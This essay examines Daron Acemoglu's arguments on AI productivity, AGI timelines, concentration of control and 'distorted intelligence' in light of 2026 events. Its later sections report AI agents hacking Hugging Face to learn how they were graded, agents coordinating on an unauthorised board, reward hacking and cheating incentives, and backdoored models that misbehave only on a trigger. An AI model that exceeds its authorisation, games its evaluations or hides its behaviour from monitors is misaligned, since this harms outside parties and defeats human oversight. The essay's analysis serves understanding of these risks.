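The 23% looks the least secure to me. It comes from a study of computer vision, or software that interprets images, which is a poor guide to how many tasks a company could profitably hand to a language model. If companies could profitably use AI for every task it can affect, the same calculation would give 2.9%. Doubling all three original inputs would give 5.3%, because the calculation multiplies them together. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested a similar figure to Acemoglu in July 2026, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu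 on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He expected AI to add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. Over ten years that comes to about 5%, nearly eight times Acemoglu's figure, and it would not require anything resembling AGI.

The method also measures only savings on work that people already do, so it does not count a new medicine unless someone adds it separately. Acemoglu said he had excluded AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists won a Nobel prize for that work a few months later. He told MIT that critics could reasonably argue that his exclusions were important or his numbers were too low.

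AI that improves AI is a more serious omission. Suppose that AI research makes up 0.2% of the economy and AI halves its cost. Under the formula, the gain is 0.1%, the same as from the cheaper haircuts. But cheaper AI research could produce better AI, which would raise all three inputs during the decade. The calculation misses this because it fixes the inputs at the start. The economist Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, thinks this effect could dominate. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years.

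### The forecast against the events of 2026

We can't yet tell from national productivity figures who is right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, close to the average of about 2% a year since 1947. This figure measures labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, and American companies have been building data centres rapidly. If capital per hour grew by 3% and capital earned 40% of income, the extra equipment would account for 1.2 of the 2.1 points and leave at most 0.9 for TFP. An AI contribution of 0.07% a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

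Acemoglu fairly says in the July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese that AI's gains have not appeared in the productivity statistics. He adds that several studies have found no significant productivity gain in companies that adopted AI. His favourite precedent is speech recognition. In 1997, Dragon NaturallySpeaking recognised words with 95% accuracy, yet consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software.

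Labour's share of income is falling. International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, reported that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The fall is consistent with Acemoglu's prediction in the 2024 paper that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, but how much of it is due to AI is unknown. Employment data give only partial support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in August 2026 that a revised study had found no widespread displacement, although an employment gap that it links to AI had widened to 19% among young workers.

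Recent mathematical results are a much bigger problem for Acemoglu, because they make his 2021 claim that AI does nothing close to true reasoning untenable. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These proofs add almost nothing to GDP, and they don't contradict his point about tasks with no clear measure of success, because a computer can check a proof.

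AI's role in AI research bears more directly on the forecast. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. This is well short of full automation, and a research programme is more than a set of half-day tasks. Even so, the 2024 method omits AI's contribution to AI research.

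The speech-recognition example is of limited help here because it concerns the years a technology takes to reach millions of ordinary users, and an AI company that uses its own models for research does not have to wait for that. Acemoglu could be right that most offices will change slowly and still be wrong about how soon AGI arrives. I think the evidence of 2026 leaves his case for slow adoption reasonably intact but badly weakens his claim that AGI is far away.

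### Treating machines as persons

In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), as reprinted in the Oman Observer, Acemoglu criticized the idea that an AI system has a personality and that safety consists of giving it good values. His example was the 2017 attack in Charlottesville, Virginia, in which a man drove a car into people at a white supremacist rally. He argued that no research on car safety would have prevented the attack, because the problem was the driver.

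The comparison works for a car, which cannot choose where to go. Alexander had already argued in 2021 that superintelligence was different. Electricity and every other general-purpose technology also help a police state, he wrote, but a superintelligent system would be a new kind of actor whose ethics people only partly control. Whether that is true depends on what the system can do without instructions. It does not have to be conscious or resemble a human being, since the argument about instrumental convergence applies equally to a paperclip-maker with no personality.

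Acemoglu's more recent version of the argument compares how people and machines learn. In *Do we need to redirect AI* (2026), slides for a World Bank talk, he wrote that people learn from a few examples, by trial and error and from one another, while machines find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He concluded that people and machines are more likely to complement than replace each other, and that imitating people is therefore a poor goal for AI.

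This is a good reason to build different products, but a weak one for thinking that machines will not overtake people. A machine could outperform people without thinking as they do, just as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird. In the exchange that Gans collected in October 2026, Acemoglu himself pointed out that plants and insects pursue goals largely on their own without being intelligent in the usual sense. If so, a system could pursue a harmful goal without having a mind like ours, and people who fear that are not necessarily confusing it with a person.

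### What talk of AGI does

Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that the more people discuss how a superintelligent AI might behave, the more they believe that AGI is imminent, and that investors then pour money in while technology executives get "another free pass". He told MIT later that year that companies were rushing to adopt AI without knowing what to do with it, and that more hype makes a change of course less likely. In his July 2026 essay, he attributed the industry's interest in automation to an ideological attachment to AGI, existing business models, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill.

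Some AI researchers share part of this view. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that concentrating on AGI, a term whose meaning is disputed, makes it harder for their field to choose good goals. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson made a related argument in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), naming a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" among the reasons companies invest too little in AI that helps workers.

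It is hard to show that the talk causes the investment. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the industry was losing its enthusiasm for the term AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called it "not a super-useful term", and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Yet a year later Acemoglu described record investment in chips and data centres. Investors may have kept believing in AGI under another name, or they may have been impressed by sales. According to Cowen, Anthropic's revenue was rising extremely fast by then.

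The claim about excuses is also odd. People who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone usually want governments to restrict AI companies, so it is not obvious why their warnings would excuse executives. Acemoglu would presumably answer that the warnings make the companies look impressive by exaggerating what they can do, and distract from what they are already doing. That answer is less convincing now than it was in 2021, because the capabilities are less in doubt.

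### Who is in control the year before AGI?

Acemoglu's most careful argument for watching the people who control AI is a thought experiment in the 2024 essay. He supposes that AGI arrives in some year, perhaps 2040, and that AI systems do not act on their own until then. The year before, AI is already extremely capable and is controlled by a group he calls Corporation X. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, it could use its AI to do so, because the safeguards it built for customers would not restrain the company itself. It might also damage democracy unintentionally, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great. Competition from a rival, Corporation Y, might only make both companies more ruthless. Even perfectly aligned AGI would therefore come too late to keep people safe.

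Even if all of this is right, it shows only that one danger comes earlier, not that the later one is smaller. A society that survived Corporation X would still have to face year T. Acemoglu's definition of T is also a problem, because he says that if AI systems begin to act on their own before AGI, T is the day that happens. AI in the year before T then need not be close to superintelligence, and Corporation X need not be powerful enough to enslave anyone. The argument works only if extreme capability comes before autonomy, and by 2026 companies were already using AI agents that carried out long tasks without supervision.

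Cowen also objected that many large American companies use open-source models, often from China, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best private ones. If that continues, there may be no Corporation X, because nobody will have enough of a lead. Acemoglu gave a roughly 30% chance that profits will go mainly to chip makers or to the companies that build applications, and admitted that he was making the number up. He still thinks that gathering all available data into one model tends to centralise power, and he pointed out that investors seem to be betting on a market with few winners.

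Alexander's complaint about the remedy is harder to answer. Acemoglu had cited China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and called for oversight from society and government, but in China the government is doing the surveillance. By 2024 he was calling for democratic action to hold governments accountable for the AI they control, as well as for stronger institutions to restrain companies. This is a sensible answer for countries that are already democracies.

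The advances of 2026 do not weaken the claim that control of AI matters, because that claim does not depend on a slow timetable. More capable AI gives more power to whoever directs it, so someone who expects AGI soon has at least as much reason as Acemoglu to ask who will own it. According to MIT, a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, a doctoral student, found that if a technology can do great damage, and that damage increases with its productivity, the best policy may be to adopt it more slowly the faster it would raise growth.

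### Acemoglu and Johnson in the summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026 Acemoglu had changed his description of AI much more than his forecast. In August he told Fortune that you had to have "your head in the sand" to still think of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that merely strings together plausible words. In the same interview, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026) by Nick Lichtenberg, he praised AI's work in mathematics but said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He told Cowen in July that models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024 and applications more slowly. He would raise his productivity numbers "a little bit, but not radically". He said AI agents might produce ready-made applications for small businesses within two or three years, which would be a "game-changer".

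In June he had conceded in Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that very large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and so AGI was "not just a theoretical issue". He doubted that it was close, because current models cannot read a room or make unexpected connections between fields. But if his forecast depends on AGI being some way off, economists cannot judge it without talking about AGI. He made a narrower objection in the Cowen interview, which is easier to defend, that the pursuit of AGI through large language models was absorbing too much energy and money.

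On 13 July 2026 hundreds of economists and technologists published a statement warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", as Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported. They thought the resulting transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson both signed, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*. Two days later Acemoglu told Cowen that he would revise his forecast only slightly. These positions are consistent, since one can prepare for an outcome one thinks unlikely, but people who worry about superintelligence ask everyone else to do the same. The statement is a small piece of evidence against the idea that talk of radical AI crowds out more immediate concerns, because its signatories used the prospect of radical AI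 to demand action on jobs and on AI that complements people.

Acemoglu also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, but this is weaker evidence of what he thinks, since someone can help survey risks without endorsing a ranking of them. He has not always dismissed the danger from superintelligence in his own articles. In one that MIT News quotes, he called AI one of the gravest threats humanity has faced and said that the risk was "not only (or even mainly)" rule by superintelligent machines.

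Johnson wrote neither the 2021 article nor the 2024 essay, so it would be wrong to attribute Acemoglu's forecasts about AGI to him. When the South China Morning Post asked Johnson in July 2026 how AI would change the job market, he said it was too early to be sure. In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong 2026), he said the likely default was that AI would replace many people who do fairly routine work, including white-collar workers early in their careers. He thought banks would still need people to manage relationships with wealthy clients, but that AI could already do much of the work of preparing statements and serving ordinary customers. This sounds more disruptive than Acemoglu's 5% of tasks, though Johnson gave no number or date.

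## Autumn 2026: AI agents break into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had told them to. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that the agents were taking a test and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

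The numbers come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Details of other attacks by OpenAI's agents came out later.

Some of the agents had noted that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning log that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR reported that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

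Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It identified two recurring problems in its model, Claude. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic called recklessness. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also blamed its own operational security and said it had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models.

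These incidents fit poorly with Acemoglu's earlier work. In his 2021 models, AI does what its owner wants and other people suffer, but OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #87*, adds that the agents also hacked OpenAI itself. Acemoglu's 2024 thought experiment about Corporation X assumed that AI would become extremely powerful before it acted on its own, but these agents acted on their own while still far from superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

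People still made the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI chose the task and, in Smith's account, told the agents to be relentless and never give up. Smith therefore thinks the agents were, if anything, too obedient. Many cybersecurity specialists saw an ordinary case of a company neglecting basic precautions. So the incidents don't settle whether to worry about the machines or about the companies. Acemoglu responded by looking at how the companies train the machines.

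### Distorted intelligence

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an essay that first appeared in September, Acemoglu (2026) says he thinks the leading AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence", meaning capable AI whose behaviour is warped by training on narrow, imperfect measures of success. He argues that the problem is not that models are too advanced.

His argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different things and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The companies want useful and honest work but can't score it, so they score things they can count: whether users approve, how long they stay, how many simple tasks the model completes, and how it does on standard tests. A model can raise all of these scores in bad ways, such as flattering users, sounding sure of a wrong answer, or cheating.

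Suppose an agent that works honestly passes a difficult test 10% of the time, and one that cheats passes 60% of the time. If graders catch half of the cheating and give it no credit, cheating still succeeds 30% of the time, so training favours it. Graders would have to catch more than five in six cheats before honest work succeeded more often. On an easy test that honest work passes 80% of the time, honesty would be the better strategy even if nobody checked for cheating. If the test is impossible, honest work never passes, so training favours cheating whenever graders miss some of it. This may be why the agent's remark that its task was impossible matters so much.

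Acemoglu's second step is that training a model for one skill may change its behaviour elsewhere. A company that wants a model to be good at coding, legal work and advanced mathematics has to train it for each. It could build a separate model for each field or, more realistically, separate applications that use only part of a general model's abilities. Instead, Acemoglu says, companies keep adjusting the weights of the whole model, the numbers that determine everything it does. Each round of training may teach the model the quirks of the test used to measure a skill along with the skill itself, an error known as overfitting, and so distort its behaviour in areas nobody was checking.

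He only suspects this, and says models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. If he is right, the companies are building "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. He proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

Acemoglu also writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. Safety researchers could agree and remain just as worried, because they doubt that companies know how to train or monitor models well enough. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a common fear among these researchers that agents will learn to hide their reasoning. Investigators know why the Hugging Face agents carried on partly because the agents wrote down their reasons.

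The essay compares AI to a car, as Acemoglu did in 2024, when he blamed the driver for the Charlottesville attack. In the new version, which appears in Norwegian in Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), most people see the AI that attacked Hugging Face as a supercar that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. Acemoglu thinks it may simply be a car with a good engine and faulty steering and brakes. He still rejects the idea of a machine with a will of its own, but such a car is dangerous whoever drives it. This is a considerable change from 2024 and brings him much closer to the people he criticised then.

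### What an experiment on insecure code found

Acemoglu's second step is the more original one, and part of it has experimental evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user (summary reprinted in Schneier (2025), *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*). They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. The models sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a selected set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original version never did.

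This confirms Acemoglu's suspicion that training on one narrow task can damage a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. It does not confirm his explanation, because Betley and colleagues trained the models to imitate examples of bad code, whereas Acemoglu is concerned with models trained to maximise a score. The examples were also deliberately harmful. An AI company that rewards a model for finishing tasks is trying to teach it something useful, and the result does not show whether that would also damage the model's other behaviour.

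One control experiment is a problem for his argument. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model was still learning to write insecure code from equally narrow training, so if narrow training were enough to distort a model, it should have distorted this one too. The difference seems to be what the examples imply about the model's conduct, since giving someone flawed code without a warning betrays them in a way that helping a teacher does not. Betley and colleagues said that a full explanation remained an open challenge. But if this reading is right, companies might prevent some of the distortion by changing the training examples, without building a separate model for every profession.

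They also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested them without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on monitoring.

It's also not clear that Acemoglu's second step is needed to explain the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking a test and tried to cheat on it, which the first step explains by itself, without any habit carried over from coding to another kind of work such as law. A model confined to a single domain would not have been much safer here if that domain was hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who have long been sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, would put more effort into AI control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even when it misbehaves.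 They think known methods would have prevented the attack. Their diagnosis is compatible with Acemoglu's, since a badly trained agent does less damage in a well-guarded system, but this incident supports theirs more directly.

### "Super and distorted"

In early October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, beginning with whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans answered that it could be both. Bostrom's paperclip-maker is dangerous because it is very capable and also distorted, in that it follows a badly specified measure and does harm along the way. AI safety research has traditionally been concerned with systems of this kind.

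Gans is right about this. Acemoglu's account of how training goes wrong is close to the first half of the argument he told people in 2021 to stop worrying about. The other half is instrumental convergence, and Acemoglu doesn't explain in his essay why a distorted system would not seek more power as it became more capable. His house-of-cards argument would answer this if distorted models broke down before they became very powerful, but he gives no evidence that they do.

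Gans also dislikes the remedy, which he describes as putting walls around the use of AI, much as a laboratory handles dangerous pathogens. He says it would discourage experiments and leave the rest to a few people. He thinks that under such a policy most of today's uses would not exist and people might never have heard of AI. He admits to a bias, because a start-up he is connected with would surely be on the forbidden list. He would rather deal with problems after they appear, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions.

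That works when the damage is small enough to repair, as it was in this case. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from people noticing rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because societies manage difficult people partly through punishment and rarely have to manage 700 who all start the same crime in one week. Gans may also exaggerate how much Acemoglu would forbid. If companies could build applications that use part of a general model, a start-up could still sell an AI tool for lawyers or teachers. A general assistant that answers anything is harder to fit into Acemoglu's proposal.

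In their essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer and Nobel Suhendra go further than Acemoglu in rejecting the idea of rogue AI. They consider the idea contradictory because a rogue AI is supposed to be intelligent enough to overcome every real-world obstacle, yet unable to see that its instructions have become absurd. They argue that people whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, while language models only continue the plot they have been given. They conclude that the recent incidents show the limits of AI's generality.

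This fits the agent that judged its task impossible and continued anyway. But it mostly shows that such a system doesn't deserve to be called generally intelligent. Hugging Face's engineers had the same work to do whether or not the agent was intelligent, and getting better at carrying out a plan doesn't make a system safer if it can't question the plan. Smith concludes, more practically, that companies will need people to keep agents on task, so AI will replace workers more slowly than many expect. If Smith is right, the incidents weaken Acemoglu's position on safety but support his forecast of slow adoption.

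### Whose objectives, and who decides?

Even if AI companies solved all of this and their agents did exactly what they were told, Acemoglu's questions "Which humans? Whose objectives?" would remain. He points out that AI leaders, whose wealth and political influence have grown enormously, don't want the same things as American workers or people in poor countries. An agent that never breaks into anyone's computer could still help an employer track its staff. Acemoglu asks readers not to confuse this wider problem with preventing rogue superintelligence, because the two need different responses.

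Gans agrees that AI companies build their own choices into their models and so impose them on everyone else, sometimes without anybody noticing. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint about the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. She says no democracy has ever made a constitution without a public convention.

Acemoglu argues for democratic control of AI. He observes that people who say AI will transform jobs, science and politics often also want experts to manage it, and he finds these positions hard to reconcile in a democracy. He lists four arguments for leaving AI to experts: politics is too polarised to decide anything well; most citizens don't understand AI; competition between companies, and between America and China, will keep development on a good path; and today's AI leaders are decent enough to trust within those limits. He finds much of this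 unconvincing. On polarisation, he replies that big decisions sometimes bring a society together.

The argument that competition keeps AI on a good path became weaker in autumn 2026. After the incidents, Demis Hassabis of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all joined calls to "pace" the frontier, which means advancing more deliberately and paying more attention to monitoring and safeguards. The industry's leaders would have no need to ask for this if competition were already enough.

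The point about expertise is stronger. Voters can't judge whether a particular safeguard will contain an agent, and the Hugging Face attack was a failure of safeguards. They can decide whether employers may use AI to watch their staff, or how much risk a company may impose on the public, without understanding reinforcement learning. Democratic control is therefore better suited to deciding whose objectives AI should serve than to preventing incidents like those that prompted Acemoglu's essay. Voters might also choose things he dislikes, such as faster automation in exchange for cheaper goods.

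Slowing down does not answer his question either. On his account, a company that trained on the same measures at half the speed would end up with the same distorted model later, and it would still serve the same people. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to change how the models are trained or what they are for. Amodei went further in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Those laws would take some decisions away from the companies. But Acemoglu suggests that rule by experts can include rule by regulators, so he could accept all of these measures and still ask what say the public would have.

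### What Acemoglu now shares with safety researchers

Acemoglu agrees with safety researchers that current models are misaligned, that the way companies train them is a cause, and that the race to advance is irresponsible. He writes that safety researchers inside the companies have "finally" conceded this last point. He had supported international limits before the attacks. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* lists him among the signers of a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree on what AI must never do, possibly including self-replication. In the new essay he calls preventing superintelligent rogue AI "the more urgent challenge" than aligning AI with society as a whole, a big change from telling newspaper readers to stop worrying about it. A paragraph later, though, he doubts that models would escape control if companies trained and monitored them properly.

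Acemoglu and many safety researchers still disagree about what happens as AI improves. He expects models trained this way to become more brittle, while they expect models to get better at pursuing the wrong goal and at hiding it. The Hugging Face agents partly support both views. Hundreds of them worked together for days, which suggests they were not brittle, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents of this kind are still incompetent at covering their tracks. If later agents do the same things and leave fewer traces, Acemoglu could still be right about the training, but his reassurance about human control would be much harder to defend.
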